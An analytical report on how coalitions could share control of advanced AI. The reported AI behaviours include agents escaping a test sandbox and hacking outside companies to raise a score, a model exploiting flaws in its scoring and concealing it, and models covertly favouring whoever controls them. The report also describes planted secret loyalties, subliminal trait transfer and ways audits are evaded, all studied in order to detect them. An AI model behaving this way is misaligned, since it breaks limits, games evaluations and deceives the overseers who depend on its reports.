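Penalties come after a breach, but readable delegates could remove the reason to cheat. Suppose members A and B have each trained a new model and must decide at the same time whether to share it. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and only 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 1 by withholding and nothing by sharing. A is therefore better off withholding either way, and so is B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with 1 each although they could have had 3 each if both had shared.

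*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by letting each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit the same program, which shares if the other program's text is identical to its own and withholds otherwise. The texts match, so both players share and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and withholds, so A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither gains by switching. A can no longer cheat before B responds, because B's response is already written into its program.

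The method also works for larger groups and less equal deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to, which is 1 in this example. B's program could always share while A's shares only half the time, giving A an average of 4 and B 1.5. B would accept this because any other program would get B at most 1. But the proof covers only one player switching programs at a time, so it does not rule out two members rewriting their programs together at a third's expense.

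### Proofs instead of matching text

Comparing programs by their text is brittle. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, two programs that behave identically will no longer match, and both will withhold cooperation.

A more robust program checks how the other program will behave instead of how its code is worded. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot, a program from earlier work whose name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will share with it. It shares if it finds one and withholds if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot shares only when the other program will too, so nobody can exploit it.

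If the limit on proof length is high enough, two copies of DupocBot will share with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. If "both copies share" had a short enough proof, each copy would find it and share, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove that both copies share, and each copy finds that proof.

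Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check their results, but DupocBot is still only a toy example. Its proof searches would be impractical to run, and today's AI models are neural networks, which are much harder to prove things about than a few lines of code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an opponent.

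Real members would probably see only part of how a partner's delegate works. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight simple programs. In one version, each program shared only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a program it would share with. When the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program it faced, every equilibrium was mutual withholding. At 48%, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. The threshold depends on the programs and the level of certainty they require, and programs that required complete certainty needed complete information.

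Duclaux and colleagues also proved that readable programs make no difference if each player can change what their program does without changing what the other player sees. A member could do this by publishing one delegate and secretly running another. The other members would need to monitor which delegate was actually in use. Testing it would not be enough if it could recognise tests and behave differently outside them.

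### What happens when language models read the rules

Language models can often work out what another agent's rules require without a proof. In Glass's tournament, nine strategies were short documents in plain English. In each round, one strategy controlled some money and could split it equally with another or keep it all. A language model read both documents and decided what the first strategy required. The winner shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept everything came last.

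Rewording a document no longer prevents cooperation, but a model can misread it. In this game, a player who received a share gained about five times what the giver lost, so a strategy that others mistook for a selfish one would lose heavily. That ratio also favoured cooperation, and members deciding whether to share weapons might gain much less relative to what they gave up.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

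The researchers then had AI agents write programs to play against each other. Agents told to deceive wrote more programs that tried to exploit or mislead their opponents, but they did not score much better than those opponents. In simulated competition over the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over and stay in place. In a more complicated game, agents that simply maximised their own score drove out both. Newer models are probably better at reading code, but they can probably also write code that better hides what it does.

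### Who controls the enforcer

A member who built the monitoring devices or trained the arbitrator could rig them. Hardware is a serious weakness, because a chip supplier could hide a flaw that its partners never find. A survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite concludes that no single method of checking chips is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

Their design is the best answer so far because it does not need a processor that both sides trust. The inspector receives the fingerprints over an optical fibre, and a passive splitter, which contains no processor, sends a copy of the light to the operator. The operator can therefore check that only the fingerprints are leaving, but cannot alter what the inspector receives. The device also has to replace parts of each message's header with random numbers, in case someone has hidden information there. The two sides generate these numbers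 together through a coin-flip protocol, so neither can choose them.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. As with approval keys, two members could still join forces against a third. None of these safeguards would reveal a secret loyalty in the AI that interprets the evidence. Each member could have its own AI auditor examine the same data in a sealed facility, and investigate whenever the auditors disagreed. This would help only members with a capable model that their partners had not trained.

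### Hidden projects

A perfect record of one data centre gives inspectors no information about another that nobody has declared. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it out of their design. A sensible cheat would choose the route with the lowest chance of being caught. If inspectors would catch 96% of secret projects in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, the cheat would build a hidden data centre and face a 30% risk.

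The largest AI projects are hard to hide. They need thousands of chips for several months, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so members could track them from the factory onwards. Staff could also report a secret project. But Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and a project staffed mostly by AI might need very few.

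Small projects are even harder to detect. Most of the six methods cannot reliably reveal that somebody is running a powerful model on a modest number of chips. Baker and colleagues think that built-in chip features and devices that intercept chips' data might detect this, but these are among the methods that need the most work.

### What the contract leaves out

No contract can cover every situation, especially when AI keeps making new things possible. A promise to share "all military models" might not settle whether a member has to share a drug-design model that could also design biological weapons.

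An AI arbitrator could deal with this by looking at the purpose of the agreement, and the members could test the arbitrator on thousands of imaginary disputes before signing. Forethought also proposes "charter tech", which would read a constitution or treaty, predict how people would behave under it, look for ways to abuse it and suggest safer wording.

These tools would reduce surprises, but a member could use the same analysis to find loopholes and keep them secret. Forethought warns of this danger if only some people have access. An arbitrator that fills gaps in the contract also makes policy, so whoever chose its standard of fairness would have influenced how those gaps are filled. The members could tell it to refer new questions back to them, but that would bring back the risk of deadlock.

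### Changing the rules at outsiders' expense

An enforcer that works for the members protects outsiders only as long as the members want it to. If they all agree to drop a promise to hold elections, nobody has broken the agreement between them. The tools might also make harmful plans easier to carry out, because plotters need to trust one another too. Forethought's warning about colluding companies and coup plotters applies particularly to the confidential tools, which could also help criminals organise. In Duclaux and colleagues' work, too, transparency encourages cooperation, which there represents collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

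Forethought replies that people will almost certainly build these tools anyway, and that the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups. It therefore favours developing them carefully and making some, such as charter tech, widely available. In one of its sketches, meant for outsiders, AI systems would compare an institution's internal records with its public statements and flag contradictions without releasing the records. Existing oversight bodies could use a simple version now, but continuous access to an institution's data would probably require new laws.

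A coalition that was already dominant could refuse to give anyone that access. Outsiders would need to get it before the coalition became dominant, along with one of the keys required to change the rules. An enforcer designed to reject every change would protect outsiders only if the original rules did, and it could keep bad rules in force for a very long time.

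## How one member could capture the shared AI

A coalition could keep its committee, votes and approval keys while its AI served one member. The AI might carry out that member's orders more readily than the others', or bias its advice in that member's favour. The other members would go on signing orders and reading reports, so they would believe they shared control and see no reason to use whatever power they still had outside the AI.

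### Secret loyalties, exclusive access and open changes

One member could capture the shared AI by planting a secret loyalty in it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a range of such loyalties. At one extreme, the model does one fixed thing when it is given a password. At the other, it looks for chances to help its beneficiary in every conversation and chooses the best method itself. Researchers have so far built only fairly narrow versions.

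A member with exclusive access to a stronger model could gain an advantage over the others without tampering with the shared one. Suppose everyone uses the same AI, but the member who runs the laboratory has had its successor for three months. That member gets better strategic advice than the others and a better chance of finding weaknesses in their agreement. Forethought warns that exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because a chief executive with the best AI researchers could plant loyalties that nobody else can detect. Exclusive access would be easy to justify, since somebody has to test a new model before the others use it.

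A member could also change the model specification openly, taking advantage of vague wording about who has the final say. The AI Futures Project suggests that a chief executive might get away with this if the people who noticed were loyal or felt unable to object. The public might see only a summary that left out the change. Members can protect themselves against this fairly easily by insisting on reading the full text and approving every edit. They could also check records of computing use for signs of exclusive access, but secret loyalties are much harder to find.

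An AI may also come to favour one member without anyone planning it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models on investment decisions, varying only the two sentences of their instructions that said whether the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models that reported to the chief executive tilted their recommendations towards that person's private interests without being asked to. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. The company said that this was unintended and arose from the model's information about its own origins. A coalition would therefore have to be careful about what information its AI has about whom it works for.

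### The company chief who keeps control

In the AI Futures Project's OpenBrain story, the company's AI is already loyal to the chief executive when the Oversight Committee takes over. The committee's members believe they share control, and so do the heads of the rival companies that lost their computing power to OpenBrain.

Those rivals distrust him, so they demand that their own AI systems examine OpenBrain's for hidden loyalties. The government agrees, but the tests find nothing because OpenBrain's AI is by then far more capable than its examiners. The rivals remain suspicious, and because they are also envious, the government and the committee attribute their suspicion to envy. The chief executive ends up making the real decisions, while the president has little more than the title.

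This scenario is fictional, and the AI Futures Project makes some convenient assumptions, including a lead of three to six months over American rivals and a chief executive who wants to seize power. If the rivals' systems had been equally capable, their audits might have worked. But the order of events is plausible. The committee started sharing control of the AI after somebody had corrupted it, so fairer voting rules would have made no difference. Anyone joining a coalition built around an existing AI would face the same problem, and would do well to examine that AI before giving up their own.

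### What auditors have managed to find

The best-known test of whether people can find a hidden goal is a blind audit that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). That is encouraging, but the audit covered only one model with one objective.

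Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour to some versions with example conversations and to others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about the hidden behaviour.

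At least one of ten guesses was right in 35.5% of the investigations when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one would probably do better. But ten guesses is generous, and a coalition would not know which kind of training a cheat had used.

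In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave Qwen models of three sizes a secret loyalty to a particular politician. They trained the models to encourage extreme, harmful acts that would benefit the politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met the conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

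They then tried five standard methods of getting a model to reveal itself through its answers, collecting 30 answers for each. When the auditors did not know whom the model served, none of the answers revealed the loyalty, even if the auditors knew what triggered it. When they knew whom it served, up to 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty.

That figure amounts to five answers out of 30, and a coalition would need only one to start an investigation. Members would also have a good idea whom to suspect, because the most likely beneficiaries are the other members. But Lamerton and Roger also trained models on data in which the planted examples made up an eighth or less of the total. No method exposed the loyalty of these models in more than one answer out of 30, and most methods never exposed it.

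Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When one in 32 conversations was planted, one of the three with the worst rating was. These are small numbers, and the method requires the member who trained the model to hand over the real data.

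Auditors can also examine what happens inside a model. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, were highly effective at catching sabotage and deception that the model never put into words. They worked even in a hidden-goal test where earlier probes had failed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting methods. Lamerton and Roger did not test such tools, so it is unclear how well the tools would detect a loyalty like the one they studied.

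A loyalty that someone deliberately plants in an AI is in some ways easier to detect than a goal that arises by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems that hide their goals, points out that whoever plants the loyalty may leave traces in logs, data and code. The AI may also need a way to recognise the person it serves, so auditors could pose as that person and see whether its behaviour changes. However, the plotter can learn which tests the auditors use and keep adjusting the model until it passes, so members should probably keep some of their tests secret from one another.

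### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data would not reveal every trait a model could learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect called *subliminal learning*. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not just numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second copy often came to prefer owls too.

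Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point for the two models makes a big difference but is not strictly necessary, contrary to what Cloud and colleagues thought. When both models came from the same original, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any comparison run, and the median rise in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

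The training method also affects how strongly a preference passes from one model to another. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. Depending on the method, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% or 87% of the time. Methods that limit how much training can change a model made the effect stronger, though they might seem safer.

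A coalition would therefore take a risk if it trained a new shared model on the output of a system one member had built, even if it checked every line. Starting from a different base model would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. However, liking cats is much simpler than serving a politician's interests across thousands of different decisions, and researchers don't yet know whether a loyalty that complex can pass through data that looks unrelated to it.

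### How suspicion can split a coalition

Because audits are unreliable, a member who has done nothing wrong may be unable to prove it. Suppose staying in the coalition is worth 20 units to B if A has not captured the shared AI and −80 if A has, while leaving now is worth 10. If B thinks the chance of capture is p, the expected value of staying is 20 − 100p, so B will leave if p is above 10%. If B puts the chance at 20%, B will leave even if A is innocent.

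The table shows how B's view changes after an audit that finds nothing. The two middle success rates come from *AuditBench* and are only an illustration.

| Chance that the audit would find a loyalty | B's suspicion after a clean result | What staying is worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20% | 0 |
| 35.5% | 13.9% | 6.1 |
| 58% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 2.4% | 17.6 |

With no audit, or with the weaker one, B leaves even if A is honest. If A expects this, A has a reason to take control of the AI before B goes, which would confirm B's fears. B might also plant a loyalty in the AI as insurance. No study has tested this on people who share control of an AI, but the reasoning is the same as in the earlier models, where allies revolt against a leader who has not cheated.

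The table also leaves out the chance that an audit wrongly implicates an honest member. Lamerton and Roger found that a model can seem loyal to one party even though nobody has trained it to be. When an automated auditor knew exactly what to look for, the smallest model gave loyal-looking responses in 70% of its conversations before any such training. Accidental favouritism of the kind seen in Grok 4 would make this worse, because an innocent member could be blamed for it and a guilty one could use it as an excuse.

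### Mutual audits

Members would have more reason to believe a clean result if each could examine the AI with their own tools. Suppose three members each have a 35.5% chance of finding a loyalty. If their chances are independent, at least one will find it 73% of the time. A clean result from all three would reduce B's suspicion from 20% to about 6%, and B would stay.

In practice the audits would not be independent, because a loyalty narrow enough to escape one set of questions would probably escape similar ones. Using different methods would help more than repeating the same one. For example, one member might search the training data while another studied the model's internal activity. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends strict limits on access to the training process, even for executives. It also recommends getting evaluation tools from a different source than the systems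 they test, since anyone who can corrupt a model may also be able to corrupt its monitor. The AI Futures Project says that ideally no single person or AI should understand the whole monitoring system.

Such rules matter more inside a coalition than at an ordinary company. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists who might tamper with a model. Insiders have direct access but limited resources, and they risk criminal prosecution. Hostile states have almost unlimited money but must first gain access. A government that belongs to the coalition could have both the money and the access, without the risk of prosecution.

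Members will find it easiest to accept audits early, before anyone knows who will get the chance to capture the AI. Forethought argues that powerful leaders in general have good reason to want protection from a coup if they don't know who would stage it. Once a member is clearly ahead, that member has less to gain from being inspected, and the others' tools may no longer be good enough to inspect it. Sharing each new model with all members immediately would help keep the auditors' systems from falling behind.

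### When the plotter cannot trust the AI either

A member who plants a secret loyalty has to check that it worked, and may find this as hard as the auditors do. A misaligned AI that was only pretending to be loyal would look the same as a loyal one until it no longer needed the member. The AI Futures Project suggests that this risk might deter people from trying.

Rivals can add to the doubt. The Center for AI Safety's *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use* describes a paper on what the centre calls "deterrence by betrayal". Adversaries might corrupt an AI so that it turns on its owners, and leaders who fear this may hesitate to use AI when the stakes are high. In one example, a developer secretly instructs its AI to betray the government during operations the developer objects to. The same fear could make coalition members reluctant to rely on their shared AI,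 even for honest purposes.

The deterrent is weaker against a plotter who will accept more risk. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many would tolerate a 90% chance of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. Suppose sole control is worth 100 units and failure is worth nothing. At those odds the gamble is worth 10, so a member with a secure share worth 20 would refuse it. But if he came to believe the others were 70% likely to cut him out, his share would be worth only 6, and he would take the gamble.

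Better auditing could also weaken the deterrent against capturing the AI. A tool that reliably showed whom an AI served would help partners catch a plotter, but a plotter who got the tool first could use it to confirm that the AI served him.

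## When AI companies act together

The dispute among OpenAI's founders over who should control it became urgent in 2017. They had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, which meant setting up a for-profit company, and they had to decide who would run it. OpenAI (2024), in an account it released while Elon Musk was suing it, says Musk asked for more than half the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive.

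Musk said his control would not last. In an email that OpenAI reproduces, he proposed that he appoint four directors and the other founders appoint three, and he expected this to "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. A board of seven would have needed six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer who threatened his majority. The other three could also have blocked his allies, which might have left the board stuck at four to three.

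Musk also told the others that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman disagreed in an email of 20 September 2017, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. They wrote that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual". A threat to leave works only while the company needs the person making it. They also reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and admitted that they had not pressed him on control earlier because they thought their shares would be valuable enough.

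Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, since otherwise he was paying for them to create their own start-up. The others feared that he would keep control once it mattered, while he worried about them leaving with what he had paid for. Neither side could make a promise that the other would believe. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

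The lawsuit did not establish who had betrayed whom. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI, accused Brockman and Sam Altman, its chief executive, of turning to profit without telling him. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust. In May 2026 an advisory jury decided within two hours that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Bloomberg Law said the case was heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

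Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from years earlier. The founders' 2017 emails are better evidence of what they feared, because they wrote them before anyone had sued.

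### What held OpenAI's staff together in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later testified that the reasons included doubts about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The business news site PYMNTS reported that the signatories said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff. Altman returned, and Toner lost her seat.

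Money was at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) considered that deal "as good as dead" without Altman. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that employees who later spoke anonymously to Business Insider also mentioned the shares and said they had little wish to work at Microsoft. Wccftech, summarising the same interviews, adds that a former employee called the threat a bluff and that others felt pressure to sign.

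Toner attributes the staff's support for Altman to fear. In an interview described in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said employees had seen him retaliate against people and worried about what would happen to them. Toner had been on the losing side, which gave her a reason to doubt that the staff really supported him, but her explanation fits the way the letter worked. Like the officers in Singh's account of coups, employees could see which side was winning, and once most of them had signed a public list, a missing name would stand out.

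Sutskever's case shows how hard it is to separate these motives. He had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and helped to remove him, then signed the letter. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. That could be loyalty to OpenAI's mission, but he also owned a stake in the company, worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

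The 97% figure shows that the staff acted together but not why, because greed, fear, affection for Altman and belief in the mission would all have led people to sign. Comparing the order in which people signed with how many shares each held would be more informative. On the present evidence, the shares are the best-documented motive, and personal loyalty to Altman is the hardest to establish, because people who only wanted to save the company would also have asked for him back.

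Shared beliefs, which Ouchi expected to hold a research laboratory together, had not stopped seven of OpenAI's leaders from leaving to form Anthropic. They could start a rival because investors were willing to fund it, and the staff could defy the board in 2023 because OpenAI was worth little without them. A company whose AI did most of the research would have less to fear from a mass resignation, as Sutskever and Brockman had predicted for individuals in 2017.

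### When a price-fixing deal can hold

Companies that secretly fix prices cannot sue a partner who cheats, so economists have worked out when such a deal, or *cartel*, can survive without a court to enforce it. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product. If they all charge a high price, they make a total profit of 100 a year, or 100/n each. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one year. The others then start a price war, and nobody makes a profit again.

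Whether cheating pays depends on the firms' patience, δ, which is how much a firm values a unit of profit next year compared with one this year. Keeping to the deal is worth

100/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100 / (n(1 − δ))

and cheating is worth 100. The deal holds if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Yearly profit each | Patience needed | Value of keeping the deal if δ = 0.8 | Value of cheating |
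|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.67 | 167 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 50 | 100 |

If firms value next year's profit at 0.8 times this year's (δ = 0.8), three firms can keep a price-fixing deal but ten cannot. Each of the ten has a smaller share to lose, but a firm that cheats still gains the whole market. Slow detection also makes the deal harder to keep. If rivals need two years to notice a price cut instead of one, three firms need a δ of about 0.82 instead of 0.67.

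### When one company could win for good

In the price model, a company that cheats profits for one year before its rivals punish it. An AI company that secretly broke an agreement to slow down might instead gain a lead so large that its rivals could neither catch up nor punish it.

Suppose three companies split 100 units of profit equally each year, but one that pulls far enough ahead will take all 100 every year from then on. Keeping the agreement is still worth 100/(3(1 − δ)) to each company, where δ is the weight it gives next year's profit relative to this year's. If cheating succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the company with nothing, cheating is worth p × 100/(1 − δ). The company will cheat if p is more than one-third. Patience no longer helps, because a company that cares more about future profits also cares more about winning all of them. With ten companies, any chance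 of success above 10% would be enough.

This leaves out the danger that makes people want to slow down. If δ is 0.9, a third of the market is worth 333 units and the whole market is worth 1,000. Suppose that a company speeding up alone has a 50% chance of winning the whole market but creates a 20% chance of a disaster, which would cost it 2,000 units. If the other two companies are racing, a company that holds back gets nothing from the market and still faces a 30% chance of disaster. Joining them gives it a one-third chance of winning and raises the chance of disaster to 35%.

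| | This company holds back | This company speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| The other two hold back | 333 | 100 |
| The other two speed up | −600 | −367 |

Three AI companies might each be willing to hold back if the other two do, but race if the others race, even though all three would then expect to lose heavily. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests a harsher problem, in which each company would race whatever the others did. To hold back, companies that truly fear a disaster may need only good reason to believe that their rivals are doing the same.

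But all the companies have to fear a disaster. If one company thinks it would lose 500 units in a disaster instead of 2,000, speeding up alone is worth 400 to it, which is more than 333. One sceptical company can therefore start a race that the others feel they have to join.

### How long real cartels last

Cartels can last for years even though their members have an incentive to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found an average life of about five years, though cartels tend either to collapse early or to survive for a long time. Zhou notes in *Evaluating Leniency* that a later sample of international cartels includes some from the 1990s that took eight years on average to break up. Economists mostly study cartels that were discovered, and those that stayed secret could have different lifespans.

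Some cartels end because the authorities catch them. Others end because members cheat or quarrel, or because a new competitor enters the market, which *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) calls a natural death. Cartels became more likely to end after 1995, when authorities stepped up their pursuit of international cartels. Those that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up.

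Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own, even though in the price model the threat of a price war keeps members from cheating. Retaliation may have destroyed these cartels, or cartels already in trouble may have had more cheats to punish. Either way, frequent retaliation is a sign that an agreement is in trouble.

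Changes in the patience of individual firms also affected how long cartels lasted, while general interest rates did not. An AI company may find it hard to wait for the benefits of restraint if it needs to impress investors this year or is running out of cash. In May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, were all preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

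None of these cartels was competing for a prize that would end competition. Their record is therefore probably a better guide to how AI companies might manage an ordinary slowdown than to what they would do when one of them was close to a decisive lead.

### What AI companies proposed in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

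A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number of signatories later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026) and included Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which corresponds to the bottom row of the last table.

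The chief executives joined in on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed. Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four firms, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

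The government did not offer to enforce a slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth and met the companies' leaders at the White House. The leaders were also divided. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are racing, so it would lose sales in a slowdown.

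Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, agreeing that companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of directors oversee it all. They also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the terms). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no deadlines, penalties or terms about speed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that every signatory already had such controls.

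The accord is mostly a set of separate pledges. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage from it that makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory still controls its own AI, so they are not a coalition in this report's sense. But regular meetings, common standards and outside auditors are things that rivals would need to build one.

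Members of a cartel can see one another's prices. A joint slowdown would need something that rivals can observe just as reliably, but a company could respect a limit on one measure of ability while improving its models in ways the measure misses. The verification tools described earlier could show how much computing power a company was using, but not what its models can do.

### The case that this is a safety agreement

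Competition normally benefits customers because companies have to offer more for less. That argument is weaker when each new model also endangers people who never bought it. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked, for example, had not agreed to take part in its test. Competition will push developers to move faster than is good for the public if they keep the profits from moving fast and other people bear much of the danger.

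A careful company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, and the public may end up no safer. An agreement is then the only way for each company to do what it says it wants to do, as it would be for the three companies in the table. The AI commentator Zvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies have to lay the groundwork early, because it will be too late to start once they need it.

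The companies have also behaved unlike a typical cartel. They made their proposals in public and asked the government to supervise them. AI Central, which is hostile to the accord, concedes that they had spent September demanding binding federal oversight and that the accord is less demanding than what they had asked for. More than a thousand of the people calling for the tools were employees, many of whom would lose money if their company fell behind.

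### The case that this is collusion

The most direct evidence for collusion is that the leaders of four rival companies publicly agreed within a day that their industry should make improvements more slowly. The subscribers argue that this makes their subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but they say the law forbids rivals to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*).

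A slowdown could be very profitable for companies that are already ahead. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because their rivals are. If they all slowed down together, they could save much of that money, keep their customers, and preserve the current ranking with themselves at the top, without having to discuss prices.

Safety rules could also keep newcomers out. AI Central argues that the accord's four layers match what large companies already have, while smaller developers and those that release their models openly would have to build them from scratch. If Congress later turned the accord into law, which the accord's text says may make sense, the signatories would have written their own rules. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce US competition law, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors.

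The membership looks selective too. Amodei openly sought in his essay to slow China's progress and widen America's lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese developers have an obvious interest in making that complaint, but leaving them out also weakens the safety argument. New competitors are one reason cartels collapse, and companies outside a slowdown could catch up while its members waited.

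### Evidence that would tell the two apart

It is easier to check what an agreement between AI companies does than why they signed it, and knowing their motives may not be enough to judge the agreement. A chief executive can sincerely fear a disaster and also enjoy having fewer competitors, and even a sincere agreement can entrench the companies that sign it.

| | A safety agreement would probably | Collusion would probably |
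|---|---|---|
| Limits | restrict dangerous abilities and risky training | restrict prices, discounts or useful features too |
| Cost to the leader | delay the strongest company's own models | hold back the followers and preserve its lead |
| New companies | admit anyone who passes the same tests | set costs that only large companies can afford, whatever the risk |
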